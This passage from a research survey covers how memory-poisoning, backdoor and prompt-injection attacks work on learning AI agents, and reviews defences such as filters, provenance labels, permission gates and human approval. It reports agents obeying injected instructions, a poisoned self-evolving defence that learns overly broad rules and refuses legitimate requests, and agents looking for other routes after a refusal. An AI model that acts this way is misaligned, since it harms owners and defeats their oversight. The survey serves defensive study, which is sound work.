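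Dash and colleagues conclude that the policies that help an agent with long tasks, such as saving widely and retrieving automatically, also make it easier to poison. This is plausible, and Letta's always-visible memory caused a similar problem in MemoryDojo. But they compared only two agents, which differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much each policy contributed. They also measured the added exposure but not how much Hermes's memory improved its work, and an owner needs both measurements to decide whether the extra memory is worth the risk.

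In the email, Slack and web page tests, the agent received the attacker's text directly, labeled as untrusted. A real agent would fetch that text through a tool, which might change the success rates.

### Whether summarising removes the poison

In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues tested whether malicious text injected into an agent's memory disappears as new text replaces it. They used two common types of memory, the first of which keeps only the most recent text. Ordinary injections disappeared from it once enough new text had arrived, but the researchers' attack stayed there for all 20 unrelated tasks that followed, because the hijacked agent kept writing the malicious text back into its memory.

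The second type searches a database for relevant entries. After 300 tasks that exposed the agent to malicious pages, the database held about 240 copies of the malicious text and some 3,000 other entries. When the agent retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 were malicious. Few agents would encounter that much malicious content, so the result shows what heavy exposure can do, not the effect of a single bad page.

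Summarising considerably reduced the attack's success rate, from about 77% when the agent saved its history word for word to about 12% when it saved written reflections and between 3% and 15% when it condensed its experience into lessons. The researchers still don't count this as a defence, because an attack that survives summarising may have become a permanent rule.

An attack designed to survive summarising can succeed much more often. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested three memory systems that extract and rewrite information before saving it. They added one malicious entry to a memory that held 2,000 honest ones. The entry had no effect until a later request contained a certain phrase. The attack succeeded between 77% and 95% of the time, while older attacks that weren't designed to survive rewriting succeeded at most 31% of the time. It still worked at least 90% of the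 time after 40 more rounds of ordinary conversation.

The agents' accuracy on ordinary questions stayed within about four percentage points of its normal level, so an operator watching it would have had little warning. However, an attacker would need to get the phrase into a later request, for example by putting it in a document that the victim asks the agent to read.

### Lessons that are true but don't generalise

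Some learning agents reflect on past cases and write general rules for future ones. Suppose a supplier's bank closes its account, and the supplier asks the office agent to pay a new account without waiting for the usual confirmation. Paying is the right decision here, but if the agent concludes that it should skip confirmation whenever a supplier reports a closed account, it has learned a rule that any fraudster can use.

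In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) attacked agents with experiences of this kind. Each case had a correct solution that would fail on most other problems. An attacker with no more access than an ordinary user supplied the cases and let the agent draw its own conclusions. The table gives results before and after the attack.

| Agent and model | Maths accuracy | Medical accuracy | Average steps in tool tasks |
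|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, GPT-4o | 91% to 40% | 87% to 43% | 1.2 to 2.9 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 99% to 29% | 93% to 69% | 1.3 to 3.1 |

The tool tasks tested whether an attacker could waste the owner's money, and the agents still completed most of the tasks. None of these attacks made an agent work for an outsider, for example by forwarding invoices. But they show that an attacker can control what an agent learns without telling it anything false about the case at hand.

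This makes the attack difficult to screen out. The researchers added a model that audited inputs and memories for harmful content, factual errors and faulty logic. On the maths tasks, it cut the success rates of four other attacks to below 15%, but reduced OEP's only from 59% to 40%. The auditor checked whether each experience was sound, but the harm came from applying it elsewhere.

The attack was weak when hostile cases were a small part of what the agent reflected on, and strongest when they were all of it. An agent that mixes experiences from many sources before drawing a conclusion should therefore be harder to fool. The hostile cases warned of serious consequences if the agent didn't use the unusual method. Without these warnings, the attack's success rate on the maths tasks fell from 59% to 15%, so a system could reasonably require independent evidence before it turns an alarming claim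 into a rule. Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest looking up a wider range of cases before adopting a rule, or having several agents debate it.

### A defence that learned to refuse honest work

A defence can also learn from experience, which gives an attacker another target. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) uses a model to judge whether an agent did something harmful during a task. If so, SED writes a general security rule, stores it and applies it to later tasks.

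Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, ran SED in AgentDojo's Slack simulation. They placed an instruction in outside content that got the agent to add a stranger to a private channel. SED correctly judged this harmful, but it often wrote a rule against adding people at all, when it should have learned only to refuse instructions to add people that come from a web page or message.

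After that one episode, the agent completed only 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, compared with all 50 without it. The success rate was 36% in this batch of runs and 52% in a second, but in both batches every run with a poisoned rule fell short of the normal result. The agent still completed all the unrelated tasks, and SED blocked all 60 attempts to repeat the original attack.

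This is an availability failure, because the system stops doing legitimate work while its protection against injections stays intact. In Barreno and colleagues' terms, it is a causative availability attack. The attacker doesn't get into the channel, but can disrupt the victim's work and may annoy the owner into switching SED off. An owner who measured only how many attacks SED blocked would conclude that it was working perfectly.

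As the agent handled more ordinary requests, its success rate partly recovered, to around 60% to 65%, but the bad rule stayed in memory.

Noor and Jiang tried two ways to prevent such rules. One gave SED a similar but legitimate request alongside the attack, so that it could learn the difference. The other was a check that ran before SED saved a rule. It generated eight legitimate requests of the same kind and tested whether the rule would block them. It also looked for a condition about who was asking. If a rule was too broad, SED had up to two chances to rewrite it. Both methods kept blocking the original attack:

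| Share of legitimate requests completed | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| After the attack, with no fix | 52% | 44% |
| With a legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With the check on new rules | 88% | 60% |

In the Nemotron runs, the check narrowed nine of the ten rules that were too broad. Some failures remained even when the rule was correct, because the agent applied it too cautiously. Neither method was clearly better, but the check doesn't need a person to supply examples.

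The attack works only if the agent first follows the injected instructions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted the injections in these tests, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. Five more direct attacks on SED also failed. For example, fake records of harmful actions did not fool its judge in any of ten cases, because the judge checked what the agent had actually done.

SED could also go wrong without an attacker. Its judge sometimes labelled legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful, and these mistakes could produce overly strict rules too. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happened.

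They tested one defence on one kind of task, but tests of another defence, Membrane, cited by Noor and Jiang, give some support for the broader concern. Membrane learns from pairs of harmful and harmless examples. When 20% of its examples were poisoned, successful attacks rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, while wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%.

A new security rule changes what the agent may do, so saving one is a high-impact action, even when it makes the agent stricter. A system that writes its own rules should test each one on legitimate work as well as on attacks, and keep the previous version in case the tests miss a problem.

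### Poisoning a model's weights

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much malicious text it takes to corrupt a model's weights. Their study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a joint project involving Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents teaching a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase. Here, the phrase made the model produce gibberish.

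About 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, while 100 did not work reliably. The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, 250 documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

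This doesn't contradict Kearns and Li's limit on corrupted data, which concerns average error, because a backdoor affects very few inputs.

The researchers didn't establish that 250 documents could teach a model anything more complex than producing gibberish, such as writing insecure code or ignoring its safety training. The largest model in the study was also small compared with today's leading models. The count excludes any documents that a developer filters out before training.

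The researchers found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training a model receives after its initial training. Fine-tuning is closer to how a deployed system would update its weights. If a provider updated a model on a million user interactions and 250 poisoned ones were enough, the attacker would need to supply only 0.025% of them. This calculation is speculative because systems that learn from use often train on ratings or on whether an action succeeded, rather than simply imitating the text.

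*LLM Hypnosis* tests learning from users more directly, but its model didn't train continuously. Neither study attacked a system that updates as often as Cursor's Composer.

Backdoors can also form without any change to the weights. Noor and Jiang describe a 2026 attack called TBA. The attacker could only send requests to an agent, but got it to learn skills with a hidden trigger. The agent still performed well on ordinary tasks.

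### How well the tested defences work

#### Filters on what enters memory

The most obvious defence is to screen text for signs of an attack before saving it. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors, separating attacks with recognisable patterns, such as commands or heavy repetition, from attacks that looked like ordinary facts or past experience.

| Detector | All attacks caught | Harmless text wrongly flagged | Recognisable attacks caught | Ordinary-looking attacks caught |
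|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% | 52% | 18% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% | 29% | 11% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% | 68% | 28% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% | 84% | 43% |

PromptArmor was the most useful of these detectors, but it missed more than half of the ordinary-looking attacks. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory poisoning helped only a little. PIGuard's overall detection rate rose to 48%, but PromptArmor's fell to 62%.

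*Utility Under Attack* (2026) found an even larger gap between the two kinds of attack. Its filter caught 83% of indirect prompt injections and flagged only 1.5% of harmless text that contained suspicious words, but it let through all 360 poisoned memories in the test. These memories were false statements, which can look exactly like true ones when they concern something like where to send invoices.

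*MemPoison* tested a filter that rejects text that a language model scores as unlikely. At the strictest setting, 40% of attacks still succeeded, and the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest setting. The paper also tested having a second model reword every memory and request. This stopped some older attacks, but the paper's own attack still succeeded between 77% and 89% of the time.

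Filters that inspect one entry at a time can also miss harmful combinations. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a benchmark by Gao and colleagues (2026) in which filters accepted records that became harmful only when an agent retrieved them together.

#### Warnings to the model

Yang, He and colleagues tested three defences that change the agent's prompt. One repeated the user's request after the outside text, another warned the model about manipulation, and the third enclosed the web page's text in markers and told the model never to obey instructions inside them. Each reduced the attack's success rate by only about 10 to 15 percentage points and left it above 60%. The two models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, were not among the most robust, so stronger models might follow the warnings better.

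#### Source labels

A label can help where a filter fails because it doesn't depend on what the text says, but it must stay attached when the agent rewrites the text. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* points out that when an agent saves a web page in its own words, the note looks like one of the agent's own harmless memories.

How the system uses the label also matters. *Utility Under Attack* tested a system that ranks memories by adding a score for relevance to a score for the trustworthiness of the source. Relevance could contribute at most 0.45 points, and untrusted memories lost 0.245:

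$$\frac{0.245}{0.45} \approx 0.54$$

To outrank a trusted memory, an untrusted one therefore needed a relevance score higher by more than half of the scale. In practice, it could not outrank even a moderately relevant trusted memory. The office agent would then rarely find what a supplier had told it, even when the supplier's email contained the answer. The paper concludes that no setting of this type of score was usable, given the measured relevance scores.

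The alternative is to let the agent retrieve untrusted memories but restrict what it may do because of them. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) uses labels that persist when memories are summarised, and adds a check just before the agent acts. Its experiments also test the labels without the check, to separate the effects of the two. They don't include CaMeL or Fides, so they can't show whether the design is better than extending one of those systems to memory.

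#### Review before saving

Another option is to have a capable model or a person decide what to save. In one of the *MemPoison* tests, Claude Opus 4.6 answered questions using memories that separate software had chosen to save, and the attack succeeded 88% of the time. In Hermes, where Claude also decided what to save, the attack succeeded 12% of the time. The two tests differed in other ways, but Claude seems to have been much better at rejecting a suspicious memory than at ignoring one that was already stored.

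The attack's success depended heavily on the model. In the same Hermes test, it succeeded 71% of the time against GPT-5.4 and every time against Kimi K2.5. The test used malicious medical advice, which safety training may help a model recognise. A note about where to forward invoices might not raise the same suspicion. The reviewers in these experiments were also models, so the results are weak evidence of how carefully a person would read the fiftieth approval request of the day.

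#### Deletion and rollback

MemoryDojo didn't test any defences, but its measurements of how malicious text spreads show why it is hard to remove. Under the tuned attack, in 63% of the later sessions where A-MEM retrieved malicious text, at least one retrieved copy had been written after the original session. For Letta, the figure was 54%. Deleting the original entries would have left those copies in place. *SkillJack* found the same problem with skills.

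An operator can restore a snapshot from before the agent first read the malicious text, but only if they know when that was. In MemoryDojo, the researchers knew the session because they had planted the text. The owner of the office agent might know only that an invoice went to the wrong address today, and would have to trace the false preference back through every note and summary that repeated it.

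## Experiments on restricting access to high-impact actions

Even if an outsider plants a false preference about invoices in an office agent's memory, the outsider receives nothing until the agent sends an email. Restrictions on actions are meant to block that email, whether the agent was misled by a message in today's inbox or by a note saved last month.

### Where a decision becomes an effect

An email leaves the system only when the surrounding software carries out the model's tool call. Before sending it, the software can check the recipient and the attachment without trusting the model's reasons for choosing them. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, argues that the security boundary belongs at this point, because the model reads untrusted text and can't be relied on to restrict its own actions.

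Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, give a short proof that a fixed rule can't correctly decide which actions to allow if it uses only the text the model reads. Suppose the same instruction to forward invoices could have come from the user or from an outsider. The rule must make the same decision in both cases, so it either allows the outsider's instruction or blocks the user's. The rule also needs a record of who wrote the text, which software outside the model can keep.

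The easiest alternative is to tell the model to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, gave three models this instruction and had them judge 150 proposed actions five times each. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. A model's five answers to the same case all agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. However, the study's headline figures count "ask for approval" as permission, on the assumption that an agent might grant its own request. A model that followed the instruction and asked was therefore counted as failing, so the 78.1% figure overstates the danger when a person reviews the requests.

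AARM specifies software that checks an AI agent's tool calls. The software intercepts each call, compares it with the rules and the session so far, and then allows, blocks, changes or postpones it, or asks for stronger authorisation. It also keeps a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. The session history matters because an agent that is allowed to read customer records and to send email could leak data by doing one after the other. Errico specifies what such a system must do but doesn't measure how well one works. Some of the system's decisions depend on judging whether an action fits the user's intent, and an attacker may be able to influence that judgement.

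### Four classes of action

Errico sorts actions by how the software should decide about them. For the owner of an office agent, it is more useful to start with what happens if the decision is wrong:

| Class | Examples | What the software should require |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open an email, look up a bank balance | Access only to what the task needs, and a provenance label on whatever comes back |
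| Reversible write | Draft a reply, move a file to another folder | Automatic permission within set folders, with a log and a copy of the earlier version |
| Irreversible or outward action | Send an email, make a payment, delete a file for good | A fixed rule on recipients and amounts, and the user's approval for anything unusual |
| Change to the system itself | Save a preference or a skill, change a permission, update weights | Approval from outside the agent if untrusted data influenced the change, a test on legitimate work, and a way back to the previous version |

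The last two classes are the high-impact actions. You can't always tell an action's class from the tool's name. Adding lunch to the user's own calendar is reversible, but inviting an outsider sends an email. Fetching a web page looks like a read, but the address can carry data out, which is a matter for egress control. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. When the software can't determine what a call will do, it should apply the requirements of the most serious class the call might belong to.

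### Permission rules for each task

*Progent* (2025) puts a layer of software around an agent's tools and checks each call against a list of rules. A rule allows or forbids a tool, can set conditions on its arguments, and can specify what happens when the software blocks a call. For the request to pay Northgate's invoice, the rules might look like this in simplified form:

```
allow   read_email   if sender = Northgate
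allow   send_money   if recipient = Northgate's saved account
                     and amount <= 500
forbid  everything else
```

A developer can write general rules for what an agent may do, and a language model can write the rest from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. This applies least privilege to a single task, so the agent gets only the permissions that task needs. For example, an agent asked to pay an invoice from Northgate could pay Northgate but couldn't email the invoice to anyone.

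The protection depends on the conditions in each rule. If the rule for `send_money` limits the amount but doesn't mention the recipient, the agent may pay anyone. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't prevent false statements in the agent's reply to the user. Progent can also use a model to revise the rules as results come in, but malicious text in a result may lead the model to loosen them.

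*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these effects with GPT-4o mini as the agent. Under Progent, the agent completed 27 of the user's tasks across 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, and two of the attacker's actions succeeded. In another test, an outsider's notice contained a false account number, and in 8 of 80 sessions Progent's revisions added permission to pay that account.

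In sessions with two requests and no attack, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions when Progent kept the rules it had written for the first request. When Progent wrote new rules for each request, the agent completed the second task in 41 of 60. A useful agent therefore needs new permissions during a session, and the software has to distinguish the user's words from other text.

### When a summary replaces the user's words

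When a session gets too long for the model, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a model-written summary, a process called compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user. Progent treats the latest user message as the user's request, so it can grant permissions based on the summary.

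In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. When the session fills up, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats this as a new request and writes a rule that permits exactly one payment, to the attacker. The rule is as narrow as least privilege requires, but it carries out the attacker's request instead of the user's.

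The researchers confirmed that the summary's position caused the problem. When the summary arrived as a user message, the new rules named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 banking episodes. When the same summary arrived as tool output, they named it in none of 28.

Better summaries only partly help. Two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, flagged the attacker's instruction as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged an account number presented as ordinary data. In one test, the user gave the agent their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice and put a different account number in it. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Rules based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote them and 59% when GPT-5.5 did,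 while rules based on the user's own messages never allowed it. When Fei and colleagues let an agent act on the rules based on the summary, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 episodes.

They also prove that no improvement in summarising can fully solve this. Let $p_L$ be the chance that a system allows a payment to an account number from a legitimate document, and $p_A$ the chance that it allows one from a forgery. If the system sees only text, with no record of who wrote each part, then

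$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

$P_L$ and $P_A$ describe the text the system receives in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could distinguish them, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). If a forged notice is written just like a real one, the distance is 0 and the system must accept both equally often.

Their solution is to have the permission system, Progent, read only the user's messages, while the agent still works from the summary. When a user's message arrives, the software attaches a tag that only someone with a secret key could produce. During compaction, it copies every tagged message unchanged. Before Progent writes new rules, a gate checks that none of these messages is missing, altered or out of order. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions.

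In 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, seven attacks succeeded without the gate and none with it as long as the agent read the summary. The gate itself had little effect on task completion. With the summary supplied as a tool's output, the agent completed 19 tasks with the gate and 18 without. It completed 27 when nothing had been summarised, so most of the loss came from the summary. An agent that read only the user's messages completed 26, though one attack succeeded that had also worked before any compaction.

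These experiments replayed benchmark sessions with a small model as the agent, and nobody has yet built the gate into a product. The gate also can't help if the user says, "Pay the account in the notice," because the account number then has to come from the notice. The software would need a way to confirm who sent the notice.

OpenAI made a simpler change in October 2026, when it stopped the reviewer that checks Codex's actions from treating summaries as the user's words. When Fei and colleagues added a false user request to a saved summary, the earlier reviewer approved the attacker's payment in 5 of 33 cases and the new one in none. However, their own similar filter failed when an attacker copied old user messages into a file that the agent could edit, and a learning agent may load its memory from such a file.

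### Fixed labels on agents and tools

Under mandatory access control, system-wide rules determine who can do what, and individual users and programs can't override them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system called SEAgent. An administrator labels every agent, tool and database in advance. As the system runs, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between them. Its rules describe paths through this graph and specify whether to allow the next action, block it or ask the user.

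In one of the paper's cases, guests at a smart home can leave messages but can't open the front door. The owner asks the agent to read the messages, and one contains an instruction to open the door. A rule could block any path from a guest's message to the door lock, regardless of what the message says. Similarly, a rule could make an office agent check with the user about any payment it makes after reading outside email. SEAgent also follows paths across several rounds of conversation and from one agent to another, where separate CaMeL agents lost track of untrusted data.

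Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against agents with SEAgent on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks through tools. These agents completed about as many tasks as undefended ones, while IsolateGPT, an earlier design that isolates each tool, lowered task success by as much as 34%. But the researchers measured security and utility on different benchmarks, so the results don't show that one set of rules could stop the attacks while allowing the legitimate work in the same tasks.

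SEAgent also assumes that the tools are trustworthy. Because its labels are fixed in advance, a single label on the email tool can't distinguish the user's accountant from a stranger.

### Permissions of everyone who influenced the action

Conflux tracks people instead of tools. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt use "principal" for any user or agent whose writing might reach the model, including outsiders, so the word "contributor" is clearer here. An action may go ahead only if every contributor who influenced it has permission to take that action. If $X$ is the set of contributors and $P(u,a)$ means that contributor $u$ may take action $a$, the permitted actions are

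$$\text{Permitted}(X) = \{a : P(u,a) \text{ for every } u \in X\}$$

The permissions come from the organisation's existing access controls. In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record using a status from Ben's report. The agent may do so only if both Ava and Ben are allowed to update that record. If Ben isn't, the agent must refuse, even if his report is honest.

When an agent reads something from another contributor, its list of permitted actions can only shrink. This resembles Biba's low-water-mark rule, except that Conflux records who contributed instead of lowering a single trust level. The order of work therefore matters. An agent that needs to send Ava's report and summarise Ben's should send Ava's before opening Ben's. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a planner that would look for such orderings, but no ordering helps when one action needs information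 from both people.

Paying an invoice is such an action. The amount comes from Northgate, which has no permission to make payments from the user's account, so the basic rule would block the payment. The user could type in the amount instead, which is safe but removes much of the reason for having an agent. The design includes a way for one person to delegate a specific permission to another, but the version described doesn't enable it in operation. Learning makes this harder, because a skill distilled from thirty suppliers' emails would have thirty more contributors, and there are few actions they all have permission to take.

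The paper proves that the rule prevents anyone from gaining permissions through the agent, under five assumptions. Every action must go through the check, the software must apply the rule correctly, the permissions must be current, they must apply to the exact action that runs, and the system must have a complete list of everyone who influenced the model. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. For example, an attacker who controls a mail gateway could change what the agent does by holding back the message in which the accountant corrects an earlier mistake. The attacker's name would never appear on the list because they wrote nothing.

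Even if all five assumptions hold, the basic guarantee covers kinds of action, not their details. Someone allowed to send payments could still influence the agent to pay the wrong amount. The published AgentDojo runs of Conflux involved only reading, so they don't measure how many attacks it stops or how much useful work it blocks.

### Separating the proposal from the approval

Accountants have long used separation of duties to prevent fraud, for example by having one employee prepare a payment and another approve it. Jing built a version of this for AI agents, dividing the work into four roles. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate permits it, refuses it or sends it to a person. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor later reviews the records. Only the planner needs to be a language model. The gate is ordinary software with 17 rules, and it makes the same decision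 on a given action whichever model proposed it.

The planner can submit an action as a structured record with a named operation and exact file locations, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a command, which an attacker could write in many equivalent ways. Each approval applies to the exact contents of the file that will run and works only once.

Jing added these two conditions after tests exposed failures. In an early version, the gate approved a description of the action, so an attacker could replace the file before it ran. Two of seven such replacements deleted a test file. Checking the file again just before running it raised the share of blocked alterations and misused approvals from 61.3% to 90.3%. Another version let the agent reuse an old approval.

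The benchmark has 313 cases, including 117 workable attempts to disguise a dangerous command. Because the same attempts were used throughout, Jing's main versions can be compared directly:

| Version | Disguised commands that succeeded | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design, without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
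| Full design, with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox is an operating-system restriction on which files and resources a program can use. It caused the last large drop in successful attacks. It also caused all the blocking of legitimate tasks, mostly because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of permitted folders. Separating the roles alone still let nearly a third of the disguised commands through.

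Jing estimated the sandbox's effect in the main benchmark with a model of how it should behave, then ran a subset of the commands in the real sandbox. Of the 66 commands that gave a usable result, five took effect. That rate was similar to the estimate, but the commands were not always the ones the model predicted. One of the five deleted a file outside the permitted area because the sandbox didn't restrict deletions on a second disk. Tests like this find errors that a reviewer of the design would probably miss.

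Before Jing added a lock, the audit log also lost about 31% of its entries when eight programs wrote to it at once. The lost entries could easily have included the one an owner needed to find out how an invoice reached an outsider.

### Passing short hints instead of documents

While the designs described so far restrict what an agent may do, *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) restricts how much an attacker can say to the agent that takes the actions. As in Willison's two-model pattern, one model (the Explore Agent) reads untrusted material and another (the Safe Agent) acts. But at each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done and may send it a short hint about what to do next.

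Unlike CaMeL's planner, the Safe Agent can change its plan as it learns more, which suits tasks such as fixing a bug, where nobody knows at the start which file contains it. The hints can be short because both agents share the rest of the context. Software cuts off or blocks hints over the length limit, another model checks each hint for signs of an attack, and the Safe Agent has instructions to treat hints as information, not commands.

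The experiment tested the design on 232 software bugs, with malicious instructions hidden in the bug reports and a limit of 100 characters per hint. The undefended GPT-5.2 agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs and obeyed 97.0% of the attacks. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% and obeyed none. A version that allowed no communication between the two agents also resisted every attack but fixed no bugs.

They then attacked the design itself. They searched for hints that would persuade the Safe Agent to do something harmful, and wrote bug reports that made the Explore Agent copy those hints word for word every time. The full attack succeeded on 11 of the 232 bugs, or 4.7%. None of those 11 attacks succeeded again when repeated five times, so luck played a large part, but an attacker who can file many bug reports can keep trying until one succeeds.

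#### The effect of the hint budget

The researchers also varied the limit on hint length from 50 to 200 characters. Longer hints let the agent fix more bugs but made attacks more likely to succeed. The utility test used only 20 bugs, so it is better evidence for the general trend than for any particular limit. At 50 or 100 characters, the system cost about twice as much to run as an undefended agent.

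Hu, Jacob and colleagues say plainly that Twin Agent "provides no formal guarantees". Its security rests on the observation that strong models are hard to hijack with very short messages. A hint of 100 characters is still large by the standards of LLMbda, where choosing among eight categories passes 3 bits. With about 95 printable characters to choose from, one hint can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 95 \approx 657 \text{ bits}$$

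and the Explore Agent can send another at the next step.

A false account number would easily fit within that limit. The attacks on the bug-fixing agent asked for conspicuous actions, such as deleting a file, which both the detector and the Safe Agent had some chance of recognizing as odd. But a hint with the wrong address for the accountant contains no odd request. The hint limit makes it harder to persuade the Safe Agent to take a bad action, but it does little against bad data, so the agent would still need a rule on where invoices can go.

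### Why the results don't produce a ranking

Twin Agent and CaMeL can be compared on AgentDojo, because the researchers ran both with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same tasks and attacks:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent, 200-character hints | 62.9% | 0.1% |

The comparison somewhat favours Twin Agent. To save computing, the researchers gave CaMeL's planner three attempts at each task instead of the usual ten, although CaMeL's original paper reported a utility of only about 35%. They also used AgentDojo's standard attack, which wasn't designed to exploit short hints. Twin Agent's utility fell much more on the Slack tasks than on average, from 90.5% to 66.7%.

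The other designs can't be placed in this table. Jing's tests begin after an agent has already proposed a dangerous command, while AgentDojo also measures whether the model follows the injected instructions. A gate that lets through 7.7% of disguised commands might therefore perform better in practice than that figure suggests, if its model rarely proposes such commands. SEAgent's result of zero comes from different models and rules, Fei and colleagues tested Progent with an older agent, and Conflux has no result to compare. The designs also address different problems, and an office agent could reasonably use several together.

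### Human approval and its failures

Almost all of these designs send some decisions to a person, who becomes part of the defence. There is now fairly good evidence of how people perform in this role.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also ran a more informative test, using commands known to be dangerous. The blog Hyrax reports that people in this test caught 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with that classifier, so an independent test would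 be useful.

Other evidence supports this. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. These shifts could partly reflect better code or reasonable trust, but they would also appear if reviewers had stopped checking the code.

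Some people stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents that work with files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session.

#### When the request doesn't match the action

Even a careful user can approve the wrong action if the request leaves out important information. In 31 of the same 290 reports, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Similarly, an agent could ask, "Send the invoice to the accountant?" when the address belongs to an outsider. A user could reasonably approve that request and unknowingly leak the invoice.

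*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes that trusted software write the approval request from the actual tool call and tie the approval to that call's effect. The user would see the full address and a note that the agent has never written to it. Jing's one-use approvals solve a related problem, where the action changes after the user approves it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user could undo the action, which would help people save their attention for payments and outgoing email.

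The model also shouldn't control when to request confirmation. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi et al., 2025) found that attackers could get agents to skip their confirmation requests. If the software requests confirmation for every call in a certain class, an injection can't make it skip the request.

Asking for approval less often should help, but only if the remaining requests are the important ones. With simulated approvers, the designs in *Approve What, Exactly?* completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 requests per task. The paper also simulated tiredness, and the best policy on when to ask depended on how quickly people were assumed to tire. Hyrax cites an encouraging figure from Anthropic that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes. People may read a whole plan more carefully than a single command,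 though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to security.

### Fixed checks behind the approval

Human approval can't be the final safeguard on a payment if a tired reviewer catches only one dangerous action in twenty. The classifier in Anthropic's test did far better, but it still missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and an attacker can try to write commands that a classifier misjudges.

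A fixed check works the same way on the hundredth request as on the first. The office agent's owner could set a daily limit on payments, allow invoices only to saved contacts, and keep permission changes in a separate program that the agent can't open. Each approval would then permit one action within those limits, and adding a new contact would require the user to leave the conversation and type the address themselves. An attacker who got a careless "yes" could still cause a bad payment, but not one above the limit or to an account the owner had never saved.

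These limits have drawbacks, as Jing's blocked tasks show. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. People who find the limits annoying may turn them off. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents also tend to look for another route when the software refuses a request. A limit on the payment tool is therefore of little use if the agent can open the bank's website in a browser. The owner has to apply the same limit to every route to the money, most reliably by setting it on the bank account itself.

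## Network design and tests of whole systems

To find every route from an office agent to the money, the agent's owner can assume an outsider has already fooled the model and work out which computers, files and accounts the agent can still reach.

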